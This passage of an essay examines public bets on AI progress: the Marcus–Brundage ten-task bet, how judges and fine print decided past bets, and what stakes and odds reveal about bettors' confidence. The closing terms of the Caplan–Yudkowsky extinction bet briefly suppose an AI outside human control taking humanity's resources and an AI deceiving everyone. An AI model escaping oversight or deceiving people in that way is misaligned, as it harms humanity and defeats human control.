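| 95% | 99% | 95% |

As with Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, the tasks are neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. If the chance of success on each task is below about 87%, correlation helps Brundage because it makes success on all ten more likely. Above 87%, it hurts him slightly, because three failures would be rare if the tasks were independent, but disappointing AI progress overall could cause all ten to fail. At the odds he accepted, correlation therefore raises the chance he needs on each task from 89% to as much as 91%.

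The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, and Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of them. If AI fails at both the book and the screenplay, it has to succeed at all eight others. If those eight were independent, AI would need an almost 99% chance of succeeding at each to have a 91% chance of succeeding at all of them.

Brundage is less likely to win if the results of the book and screenplay tasks are correlated. They probably are, since a model that writes poor fiction will probably write poor screenplays, and the same panel will judge both. Suppose each of these tasks has a 50% chance of success and the other eight have a 90% chance each, all independent. Brundage then wins about 75% of the time. If the book and the screenplay always succeed or fail together, this drops to 70%, because he more often uses up both of his permitted failures on them.

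### Is eight out of ten more than human-level?

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI. They described four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as work for experts, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. An AI that completed the first six tasks but none of the last four would fall two short of the eight needed.

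One reader who was optimistic about AI told Marcus that he had probably got favorable terms, because few people can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. Another asked to join Marcus's side of the bet even if AI had to succeed at only six or seven of the tasks.

Scott Alexander agreed with Tamay Besiroglu that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Marcus's public statements sounded to Alexander like claims that AI is mostly hype, yet the bet was about extraordinary achievements. Alexander worried that AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall just short of a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. Under the terms, however, Brundage would still win if AI could make the discovery and do the seven other tasks that don't require prize-caliber writing.

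### The tasks in December 2026

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero." He gave no results for individual tasks. Under the bet's terms, the judges can also credit a task that nobody has attempted, so zero is probably too low.

Reading a new novel is the task AI has most likely achieved. Taylor checked the tasks at the end of 2025 and thought AI could perhaps pass this one, and models have improved a great deal since. A fair test still needs a book published after the model was trained, so that the book can't be in the training data. The movie task also requires interpreting faces, silences and jokes, and knowing when to laugh is hard to score.

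People also disagree about what happens in some movies. Readers of the post by Marcus and Brundage argued over whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. One of the two bettors replied that when a scene is deliberately ambiguous, an AI could give a great answer by saying that it is hard to tell and offering considerations on each side. One reader insisted that the killer's habit of checking his shoes for blood settled the question, and that an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI.

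The biography and brief tasks both depend on whether AI can avoid inventing facts, which Marcus listed in September among the things machines still struggle with. Stanford researchers used a benchmark built from documented AI hallucinations to study four US state courts, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI experts predict what will happen in 2026*. But mistakes by ordinary users don't show what a careful system could do with a $1 million budget. A program can look up every case in a legal database and reject any that don't exist, so made-up cases should be the easier part of the brief to fix. The judges decide whether the brief is persuasive and the obituary engaging.

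The terms don't specify how many briefs the AI has to write, and one reader complained that this left the bet open to cherry-picking. A system that invents a case in 1% of its briefs would pass a test of one brief 99% of the time, but would get through 100 briefs without inventing a case only 37% of the time. Alexander's image bet allowed the best of ten tries, but a panel that cares about reliability would presumably require a long run without a failure.

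The games task is to play "almost any" new game well after a short time with it. That could include fast action games, puzzles and long strategy games, and experience with published guides to old games would help only a little. Marcus has reported no trial that meets these conditions, so his count of zero is weak evidence on this task. Of the four tasks that he and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage, this one is probably the least certain.

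The coding task is harder than it sounds because the code must be "bug-free", and professional programmers seldom write 10,000 lines without a mistake. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to reproduce an interactive web page for a complex economic model. The page worked, but it had so many factual errors and missing parts that it was unusable. The researcher gave a 10% chance that an AI would succeed on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. Newer models are better, and an interface is only one kind of program, but the example shows that code can run without doing what the user wanted.

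The difficulty also depends on the program and the language it is written in. A reader pointed out that the core of an operating system is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, the site where Marcus publishes, and that 10,000 lines contain much more logic in some languages than in others.

Formal proof might eventually let a computer check whether code is bug-free. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a push at the big AI labs to rewrite important software so that it is secure by construction, now that models are good enough to prove things in Lean. But a proof only shows that a program matches its specification, so if a non-expert describes the wrong thing, the program can be provably correct and still useless.

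The original wording of the proof task covered any proof in the literature, including some that rely on hundreds of pages of other work that nobody has put into computer-checkable form. After Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis discussed an easier test, which Marcus and Brundage added as a footnote. The judges would choose 20 papers from different areas whose proofs cite only results already in formal libraries, or can be traced back to such results with a limited amount of extra reading. The AI would have to convert the proofs in all 20 papers into computer-checkable form.

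That is still strict, because a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. It would need a success rate of about 97% for an even chance. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows that AI can help to produce formal proofs on an enormous scale. This test is not quite the same task, because the AI has to start from a human proof and translate it. A panel could reasonably expect AI to pass the test by the end of 2027, if it cannot already.

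Brundage's strongest argument on the tasks at the limit of human ability comes from the mathematical results of 2026. According to reported costs, OpenAI's ten August results were well within the suggested budget, but its Navier–Stokes result cost about 40 times that budget. The Riemann proof had substantial human help, but the bet's terms allow little or none.

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would also have to decide whether a theorem can be a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. A theorem might also not count as "paradigm-shifting", because solving a famous problem doesn't necessarily change how a field thinks, and Litt still considered AI arguably worse than people at building theories. One reader suggested in 2024 that a specialized system like AlphaFold, whose developers had just won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, could meet the criterion. But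 people designed AlphaFold and chose its problem, and Marcus and Brundage wanted systems with some generality.

Judging the books and screenplays depends most on taste. "Caliber" means that the AI doesn't have to win a real prize, but the panel must decide what would deserve one, and real prize juries often disagree. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns text-heavy games. *Hurtling through 2026* asked whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen*. The verdict in mid-2026 was that it clearly could not yet. A prize-caliber book needs better prose than either game, though it doesn't need working puzzles.

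A reader suggested a blind test in which judges read unfamiliar books, some by AI and some by prizewinners, and try to tell which is which. This would stop judges from marking a book down because a machine wrote it. But it would turn the task into something like a Turing test, and an imitation could be convincing without being good. The task also requires both fiction and nonfiction, so one brilliant novel would not be enough.

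| Task | Rough position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Movies | Plausible |
| Novels | Probably within reach |
| Biographies | Plausible, depends on the quality standard |
| Games | Uncertain |
| Briefs | Plausible, depends on the number tested |
| Code | Disputed |
| Books | No clear success |
| Screenplays | No clear success |
| Discoveries | Disputed |
| Proofs | Close |

If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, Brundage needs to win every other task in the table, including games, code and discoveries. Models have another year to improve, and some of the plausible tasks may soon look easy. But he would still need the judges to accept all three of the uncertain or disputed tasks, and their decisions depend heavily on how they interpret "almost any", "bug-free" and "paradigm-shifting".

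### What forecasters and the bettors have said

In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, the bet would cost him about $16,300 on average if he gave money only when he lost. The forecast is almost two years old and predates all 2026 results, so it is a poor guide to his chances today.

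The same page listed a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's five tasks from 2022 before 2030. Forecasters evidently thought Brundage had agreed to a much harder list with a shorter deadline, but did not share Marcus's general doubts about AI.

Forecasts for single tasks also tend to use easier standards than the bet. Before the mathematics results of late 2026, traders on Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* gave AI an 83% chance of succeeding at the proof task by the end of 2029. The person who runs the question will accept a system that can convert 75% of the year's new mathematics proofs on the preprint server arXiv. A system with a 75% success rate would pass the bet's test of 20 papers only about 0.3% of the time. The code task had an 80% chance on a related question, but the standard there was "reasonably" bug-free code.

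In his predictions for 2025, Marcus wrote that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor graded this prediction as correct, as did Marcus in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he also predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He repeated the prediction for 2027 at a technology event in Dubai in December 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

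Brundage said in 2025 that he expected, "very roughly," something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, with very big developments before then. An AI that fits that description might still fail to complete eight of these ten tasks. He also warned that AI dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident seemed likely to arrive in 2025. Taylor graded that prediction as probably false. Neither Brundage nor Marcus appears to have conceded the bet.

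### A bet without its terms

Marcus and Brundage published their terms in one place, which makes them easy to find. But traders on Manifold first bet on an earlier version from the pair's discussions, and someone had to update the question to match the final text.

Marcus also made a bet with Christian Szegedy in October 2022. Szegedy works on autoformalization, the use of AI to turn ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check (TWIML AI, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, 2025). He asked about the bet in October 2026, but the online thread containing it seems to have disappeared, and no primary record of its terms appears to survive in public.

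Mathematics is a natural guess for the subject, given Szegedy's field, but the proposition, deadline and stakes are unknown to outsiders. David Levy's chess bet also had no written terms, but he and his opponents agreed afterward on what they had bet. Without the thread, Szegedy and Marcus would have to rely on memory or private copies, and outsiders cannot tell who won.

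## How terms, judges and fine print decided the outcomes

| Bet | Proxy milestone | Judge | Threshold | Deadline | Result, or status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and four AI researchers | Chess match against Levy | The rules of chess | Win the match | End of August 1978 | Levy won |
| Kapor and Kurzweil | Turing test with two-hour interviews | Three judges, chosen by a committee | Two of three verdicts, plus a ranking | End of 2029 | Open |
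| Caplan and Barnett | Economics midterms | Caplan, with an appeal to Tabarrok | A's on five of six | January 30, 2029 | Open, though Caplan expects to lose |
| Alexander and Vitor | Pictures from five prompts | Gwern, if they disagreed | Three prompts, best of ten pictures each | June 1, 2025 | Alexander won |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two takers | Seven milestones | Mostly published results | Two of seven | Start of 2026 or 2030 | Both men conceded in 2023 |
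| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold | Olympiad marking | Gold medal score | 2025 contest | AI reached gold |
| Besiroglu and Litt | Research papers | Litt | *Annals* quality, $100,000 each | March 2030 | Litt conceded in 2026 |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks | A panel | Eight of ten | End of 2027 | Open |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | US real GDP per capita | Bureau of Economic Analysis | 15% above the earlier peak | End of 2033 | Open |

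Five of these nine bets have ended, and a named judge ruled only in the image bet. Levy's match and the olympiad produced scores, while Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt gave up before anyone had to decide. The open bets will probably depend more on their judges, because in three of the four someone has to decide what counts as human, an A, or a Pulitzer-caliber book.

### Five kinds of judge

A bettor who also acts as judge costs nothing and usually knows the subject, but may be biased. The evidence of bias is mixed. In 2022 Alexander credited Google's Imagen with three of five prompts, while Surge AI's raters credited it with one. But Caplan marked GPT-4 more generously than Barnett did, although each had a financial reason to do the opposite. Only $500 was at risk, so this is weak evidence about how bettors would judge for $100,000. Trying hard to be fair can also change the terms of a bet.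 Litt promised to decide unclear cases in Besiroglu's favor, which in practice lowered the threshold.

Judging can still be biased when both sides take part. Manifold's question about the olympiad forecasts would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and one trader complained that this favored yes. If each man independently had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a result, at least one would accept it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). Requiring both to accept would cut this to 1%, but then either man could block a valid result.

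Outside raters protect against a bettor's wishful thinking, but they can't make an ambiguous prompt clear. Surge AI had 20 raters compare pictures from Imagen and DALL·E without knowing which model had drawn which, and the cat prompt divided them because some thought the robot might be the one in the top hat. Small groups of raters are also unreliable in close cases. If 60% of all possible raters would accept a picture, a panel of ten would give it at least six votes only about 63% of the time.

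Raters may also have their own interests. Surge AI sells human evaluation of AI models, and its post described the company as AI optimists. After ruling against Alexander, it offered to raise the stakes if he wanted to resume the bet, which could have given it a financial interest in the result it was judging.

An appointed panel can handle unforeseen situations, but it is slow, expensive and hard to predict. If Kapor or Kurzweil is unavailable, Kurzweil's rules require the Long Now Foundation to fill his seat with whoever best represents the views in his 2002 essay. The committee has to decide for itself how to break deadlocks. Marcus and Brundage must agree on their judges, and their terms have no fallback if they can't. If they wait until the end of 2027, whoever seems to be losing will have a reason to object to every candidate.

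Appointing an arbiter late can still work. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of lab-grown animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly. The bet went to an arbiter, who had to define the terms as well as apply them. The parties to the growth bet also put off choosing an arbiter and are relying on similar goodwill, with $300,000 at stake.

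An expert institution such as the olympiad has skilled graders with no stake in the bet, but it designs its test for people, so bettors have to add rules for machines. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* allowed the AI the same two sessions as the contestants, barred it from the internet and required a report within a month, but set no limit on computing power. Traders disagreed about repeated attempts. One argued that a system writing computer-checkable proofs could make a billion attempts, while a system writing ordinary prose would get one, because nobody would grade ten.

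Experts can also disagree about whether a proof is correct. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI companies a week to prove ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from the mathematicians' own unreleased papers. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia appeared to prove six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, but experts disagreed about one of them. The result of a bet that Aletheia would prove at least six would have depended on which experts the bettors asked.

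A published statistic avoids most bias and costs the bettors nothing, but it may not measure what they disagreed about. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a 2016 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists, so employment is relevant. But he had also said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, which could have happened even as their numbers rose. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the verdict blind and agreed with it, but their agreement can't make up for a poorly chosen measure.

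Terms based on official figures can also be ambiguous. In a bet on AI and the economy, the writer Freddie deBoer included the condition that no "occupational category" of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics would lose half its jobs by February 14, 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling asked how broad a category had to be. DeBoer could lose the bet just because one tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

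### Recurring faults in the terms

An AI can reach a proxy milestone without having the full ability the milestone was meant to indicate. GPT-4o passed all five prompts in the image bet but still failed on longer ones. Marcus accused Alexander of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then acts as if they had proved a bolder one. He also borrowed the cognitive psychologist John R. Anderson's point that different mechanisms can produce the same output, so you can rarely tell from a single success which mechanism produced it.

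Marcus had an interest in playing down the result, but a judge who expected Alexander to win had similar doubts. Chen asked in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* how well the bet measured image understanding when DALL·E 3 could come so close to winning despite its failures.

Small changes to a threshold can decide a bet in advance. Barnett and Besiroglu required 80% on every MMLU subject instead of 80% on average, which turned a milestone that GPT-4 had passed into one that was almost impossible to meet honestly. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* thought its crash criteria had become impossible to meet, and that not even a solar storm that disabled every electronic device until New Year would be enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the revenue thresholds for 2025 and presumably those for 2026.

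An AI may have a capability that nobody has tested. *AGI When?* is a bet on the year in which an AI exists that can pass a demanding Turing test, but nobody runs such a test regularly. One trader asked how anyone could know that current AI wouldn't already pass. Another sold their shares, partly because the answer depended on whether anyone organized a test. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by letting their panel credit untested abilities, although the panel then has to guess.

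Marcus and Brundage's bet is less clear about human help. They suggested a budget of ten person-weeks per task, but the books, screenplays and discoveries must have "little or no human involvement." It is unclear whether ten weeks spent preparing a system to write a novel would count as involvement in the novel. Their footnote on proofs is also incomplete, because it limits the extra reading to "N [TBA]" pages. The judges can choose far fewer papers if N is 10 than if it is 500.

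Time limits also matter. One trader in an olympiad market pointed out that, without them, a program that listed every theorem of standard set theory would eventually solve all the problems.

Wording can also seem clear until something unexpected happens. Someone who wanted the 2030 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet proposed calling it off if the major labs deliberately slowed AGI development. OpenAI then revealed that it had spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and another reader asked whether this counted. The reply was uncertain, because OpenAI had built the model quickly but released it slowly. The clause was probably meant to cover an industry-wide pause, but it didn't specify how many labs had to slow down.

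A reasonable rule is to follow a bet's wording where it is clear and the bettors' intent where it is ambiguous. This works only if both sides can agree on what they intended, so it helps to write down the bet's purpose along with its criteria.

### What a concession settles

When a bettor concedes early, the winner gets the money sooner and nobody has to argue about whether an AI worked autonomously. The concession is also credible, because people rarely exaggerate their own defeats. Barnett also published a review of his mistakes, which taught readers more about benchmarks than paying in 2026 without explanation would have. In the comments on his and Besiroglu's offer, he admitted to errors as small as carelessly using 2022 dollars in an inflation adjustment. He concluded that making a good bet on AI timelines is "really, really hard."

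But someone who concedes before the criteria are met is only forecasting a loss, and other people can read too much into that. One reader argued that because Barnett had conceded so early, he should accept the view he had bet against, that extremely dangerous AI could arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, and still expected AI to take much longer to transform human life.

When a bet isn't indexed to inflation, the loser also has a financial reason to delay conceding. When Caplan declined to concede in 2023, he added that inflation was eroding the real value of the repayment. At 3% inflation, $500 paid six years late is worth about $419.

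Conceding a bet is more awkward when other people have bet on its outcome. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* was still open in February 2025, more than a year after both men had conceded. Its traders were betting on the written milestones, so somebody still had a reason to check them. The Manifold question about Litt's bet is harder to settle because Besiroglu made it depend on Litt's judgment. If Litt's concession counts as that judgment, traders who backed AI should be paid for something he thinks has not happened yet. Otherwise, he still has to judge papers in 2030 for a bet he has already conceded. A trader on *AGI When?* expected uproar on the prediction markets if Kapor or Kurzweil conceded without a test.

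A loser could pay early and still run the test. Caplan could pay Barnett now and grade six exams in 2029, which would take him perhaps a day or two. This would keep the benefits of conceding early and produce a result others could check. It is less realistic for the Turing test bet, since few people would organize at least 72 hours of interviews after one side had given up.

### Disputed questions on forecasting sites

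A dispute over wording on a forecasting site can affect hundreds of people, and no one person can end it by conceding. *Time* magazine named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025. The real-money prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket both decided that AI itself had not won, according to interest.co.nz. But they disagreed about whether one of the architects counted as a winner, so a bet on Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, won on Kalshi and lost on Polymarket.

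Metaculus tries to prevent disputes by asking about tangible facts. In its guidance, it replaces "When will the United States collapse?" with a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. The new question is easier to answer, but a country could lose many points without collapsing. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* noted that it is not uncommon for a Metaculus question to have a fairly clear common-sense answer that differs from the official one because of a technicality. The commenter found the average Manifold question far too vague, but thought that demanding Metaculus's precision would stop many people from asking questions at all.

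Naming a judge makes it clear who decides a question, but forecasters then have to predict how strict that person will be. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction market users gave Chen a 62% chance of accepting a win in the image bet in 2023, and some were furious when he refused. Alexander later decided that the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, which got some pictures right by coincidence.

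Clarifications are the easiest remedy for unclear terms. On *AGI When?*, the last available year was 2049. A trader who had bet heavily on later dates worried about losing everything if the answer was 2051, but the question's managers had already clarified that 2049 also covered all later years. Manifold also adds AI-written summaries of a creator's comments to the question, as it did for Besiroglu's question.

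However, traders don't always have an incentive to ask the creator for clarification. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader said that someone else would probably see the creator's answer first and profit from it. Another preferred to bet on their own interpretation before asking. Polymarket relies more on the spirit of a question. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* explains that people often assume they understand the intended meaning until a dispute arises, and that clarifications then define it. By then, traders may have bet on conflicting interpretations.

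If a question's creator is inactive and the result is ambiguous, three Manifold moderators can decide it about a week after it closes, but only if they all agree. Otherwise they annul the question by resolving it as "N/A." Requiring unanimity protects traders from one moderator's odd reading, but if each moderator independently had an 80% chance of choosing the more natural interpretation, all three would choose it only 51% of the time. Forecasters have also recruited panels of AI researchers for questions that need technical judgment, which lets them ask about things that no published number measures.

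Annulling a question cancels its bets, which seems fair when nobody can tell who won, but it also takes winnings away from traders who read the question carefully. One Manifold user argued that a trader's demand for annulment is a strong sign that the question should not be annulled, presumably because traders who expect to win seldom ask for it. Manifold planned to stop creators from annulling questions in typical cases, because some traders were cashing out profits that an annulment later took back. A compromise is to resolve the question to a probability, such as 70%, so both sides get part of the payout.

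### Redrafting the dishwashing clause

The dishwashing-robot clause in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet was one of the hardest to judge. The detailed criteria set a time for taking out and stacking at least ten dishes, but measure errors over "full loading-and-unloading tests." It is therefore unclear whether a robot that could unload a dishwasher but not load it would qualify.

The error rate had to be below 1%, but the terms set no minimum number of tests. A robot that failed one test in ten would still have a 35% chance of passing ten tests without a mistake. The clause excluded pre-programmed movements but had no rule about remote control by a person. The robot's own developers would probably decide any dispute.

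Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a question about a benchmark of AI research tasks, avoids several of these faults. It names one source for the score, has a rule for scores that fall exactly on a boundary, and excludes systems with unfair advantages over the people in the comparison. A version of the dishwashing clause along the same lines could read:

1. Developers finish the robot and its software before January 1, 2030, and don't change either afterward.
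2. In each trial, the robot loads at least ten dirty dishes into a household dishwasher, runs it, and puts every dish in a cabinet.
3. The developers announce a single series of 300 trials in advance, with 30 in each of ten kitchens that are new to the robot. They may not restart the series.
4. The robot makes errors in at most two trials. An error means that it breaks or drops a dish, or fails to put one away.
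5. Excluding the wash itself, its average time is less than 1.2 times the average for five adults in the same kitchens.
6. Nobody controls or advises the robot during a trial. It may cost any amount.
7. The developers publish unedited video of all 300 trials by June 30, 2030. Otherwise, the proposition is false.
8. A judge with no stake, whom both bettors name at the start, decides from the video. They also name a substitute.

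Three errors in 300 trials would be exactly 1%, so the limit of two keeps the original threshold. If trials are independent, a robot with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this part of the test about 81% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 6% of the time. Allowing no errors would be too strict, because the robot with the 0.5% error rate would then fail 78% of the time.

The extra six months leave time to test a robot that exists at the deadline but hasn't been tested. Judging from video keeps the judge's costs down, since stakes of $500 would not pay for a laboratory. It also means that Barnett's opponents could lose because a company with a good enough robot did not publish video of it, but they would know this when they signed.

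Barnett and one commenter disagreed about whether dishwashing belongs in a bet on AGI, which better wording can't settle. Barnett thought it would be baffling for AGI to be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. The commenter replied that an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

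## What stakes and odds show about confidence

Miles Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000 on fast AI progress. Ray Kurzweil sounded just as sure of his forecast in 2002, but he staked $10,000 to win $10,000. Brundage may well have been more confident, but the odds don't establish it, because Kurzweil bet through Long Bets, which allows only even stakes. Years before most of the bets on AI, economists were arguing about how much anyone can infer from a bet, and many of their points apply here.

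### The tax on bullshit

Nate Silver offered to bet that his forecast of the 2012 US presidential election was right, and the New York Times' public editor thought he was wrong to do so. In *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, whose title became a slogan for advocates of betting, Alex Tabarrok (2012) argued that the Times should instead require its pundits to bet.

He also suggested a way to do it, quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*. The Times would bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied. It would choose the side at random and reveal it only after the election, so Silver would have no financial reason to favor either candidate. But if the bet always paid the winner the same amount, Silver would break even on average whatever probability he published. An accurate forecast would only make his income less variable, so the plan works best on forecasters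 who dislike risk.

Bryan Caplan went further than Tabarrok. According to the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted on Econlib, Caplan thinks scholars should be ashamed if they don't publicly bet on what they say. Cowen feared that this would become "a tax upon ideas." Caplan replied that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

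In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, Caplan wrote that bets clarify what people disagree about and make errors more expensive. He treated a single win as limited evidence in the winner's favor and a long record of wins as a strong sign of good judgment. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, he said Tabarrok and the economist Robin Hanson held a similar view, that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think.

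Caplan thinks people who refuse all bets know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. This claim is harder to defend. Another post on Econlib compares it to boys who dare a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and call him scared when he won't, though he might just be polite. Others, like Musk, may get too many challenges to answer. *Some points on betting* says its writer was often bombarded with challenges, and guesses that Cowen, who had over 20 times as many Twitter followers, found them exhausting.

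The economics writer Noah Smith objected that even people who bet may not reveal their beliefs. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, he argued that the risk of a bet depends mainly on the bettor's other assets. His own bets on inflation were an example. According to *Betting odds* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong gave Smith 50 to 1 that inflation would not go over 5%, and Smith then gave Patrick Chovanec 25 to 1 on the same question. If each bet was for $100, Smith would win $5,000 from DeLong and lose $2,500 to Chovanec if inflation went over 5%, and would break even otherwise. Neither bet showed what he expected, because he could not lose money overall.

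Tabarrok accepted the example but thought it was unusual. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he pointed out that many bets create a unique asset that a bettor can't easily offset elsewhere. This is true of most bets on AI, since their outcomes, such as an AI's grades on Caplan's midterms, aren't traded on any stock exchange. Bets on economic growth are easier to offset. Someone who owns many shares in AI companies could bet against explosive growth as a kind of insurance, since a boom would raise the value of the shares and cover the lost bet.

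A bet can also insure against disappointment. A commenter on *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs* recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes, which he had spent years studying. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing, and if they didn't, he would at least win the bet.

### Odds give a limit, not an estimate

Even when a bettor cares only about money, accepting a bet shows only an upper or lower limit on the probability they assign. Suppose Alice gives a milestone a 20% chance and Bob gives it 40%. As a commenter on *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%* pointed out, both would rather bet at any odds between those figures than not bet. If they settle on 30%, Bob risks $30 to win $70, and each expects to gain $10 on average.

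The stakes alone show only that Bob's probability is at least 30% and Alice's is at most 30%. Bob could be 95% sure and have found a good deal. Knowing which offers he refused would narrow the range. If he turned down a chance to risk $60 to win $40, he would probably be less than 60% sure. But people rarely publish the offers they turned down.

The limit is also less exact than it looks, because bettors consider more than the stakes.

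A reader of Caplan's blog mocked the idea of showing sincerity about serious matters by betting sums that are tiny relative to the bettor's income. A person can risk $100 on a belief they barely hold, and pride may matter more to them than the money.

**Publicity.** In February 2016 the journalist Steve Pearlstein bet Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination. Betting markets gave Cruz about a 10% chance, so Pearlstein could have won about $450 there with the same $50. Readers of Caplan (2016) wondered why Pearlstein had accepted poor odds, and one suggested that part of the reward was appearing on a popular blog. Another reader doubted that someone who sells intellectual skills would want to be introduced as the loser of a bet.

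Most people are risk-averse, meaning they dislike losing $40,000 more than they would enjoy winning it. Suppose two bettors each have $100,000 and value every doubling of their wealth equally. The one who risks $10,000 to win $40,000 needs about a 24% chance of winning to break even, instead of 20%. The one who risks $40,000 to win $10,000 needs about 84% instead of 80%. Someone who accepts a large bet despite disliking risk is therefore more confident than the plain odds imply. The effect almost disappears for a $500 bet.

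A delay in payment matters most when it affects the two sides differently. Barnett paid Caplan in advance, which raised the chance of winning he needed to break even from 50% to about 63%. In the growth bet, MacAskill's side could collect within a few years if growth took off, but Moll's side has to wait until 2034.

**Charity.** If Brundage sees some value in Marcus's choice of charity, his break-even point could fall from 91% to around 82%.

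Bettors need to be more confident if the judges might wrongly rule against them or the other side might not pay. If Brundage thought the panel had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a real success, he would need to be about 96% sure of the success itself. If MacAskill sees a 10% chance that Moll won't pay, his break-even point rises from 20% to about 22%.

### When winning money is worth less

AI can change what the winnings are worth. Someone who wins a bet on explosive growth gets paid when many people are much richer, so an extra $40,000 may matter less to them. On Astral Codex Ten, a commenter offered $1,000 to someone who expected AI to take their job, and joked that the winnings might be worth less than "10 bottlecaps" by then.

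Let m be the value of a dollar won, compared with the value of a dollar lost if the bet goes the other way. A bettor who risks L to win W then gains, on average,

pmW − (1 − p)L.

Setting this to zero gives the adjusted break-even probability

p = L / (L + mW).

With m = 1, this is the ordinary implied probability. The table applies the formula to MacAskill's $10,000 against Moll's $40,000.

| Relative value of winnings, m | Break-even chance of fast growth |
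|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

If m is 0.25, MacAskill's side has to think explosive growth has at least a 50% chance, although the official odds imply only 20%. The same adjustment applies to Moll, who can take the bet while thinking the chance is well above 20% if he would hardly miss $40,000 in a booming economy. With m at 0.25 for both men, the probability that divides them is 50%.

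An m of 0.25 is fairly extreme, though. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, they would have to be four times as rich in the world where they win as in the world where they lose. Growth of 15% in one year would not make them that rich by itself, but a large holding of AI shares might.

The value of m can also be above 1. A programmer who loses their job to AI could badly need the $1,000 that the commenter joked about. MacAskill's winnings would fund work on AI safety or similar risks, and he might think such work is more valuable if AI is advancing very fast, or that the money would arrive too late to help. Without knowing m, nobody can work out his probability from the 4-to-1 odds.

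### Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on the end of the world

A bet on human extinction is the extreme case of this problem. A pessimist who is right will be too dead to collect, so m is zero and the formula gives a break-even probability of 100%, which means no ordinary bet is worth making. To solve this, the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and repays it with a bonus if humanity survives.

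Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017, and Caplan (2017) published the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky wrote the details:

- If biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, the world has not ended and Caplan wins.
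- The world has ended if no such humans are left and an AI outside human control is using most of humanity's future resources in space for things of little humane value.
- Caplan would win if a person deliberately ended the world in a specific way with an AI they controlled. He would not win if someone built an AI and simply turned it loose.
- If everything looks normal in 2030, the world counts as not having ended, even if it might be a simulation or an AI might be deceiving everyone.
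- Caplan's heirs can collect the money. Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay it only if they inherit more than $200 from him.

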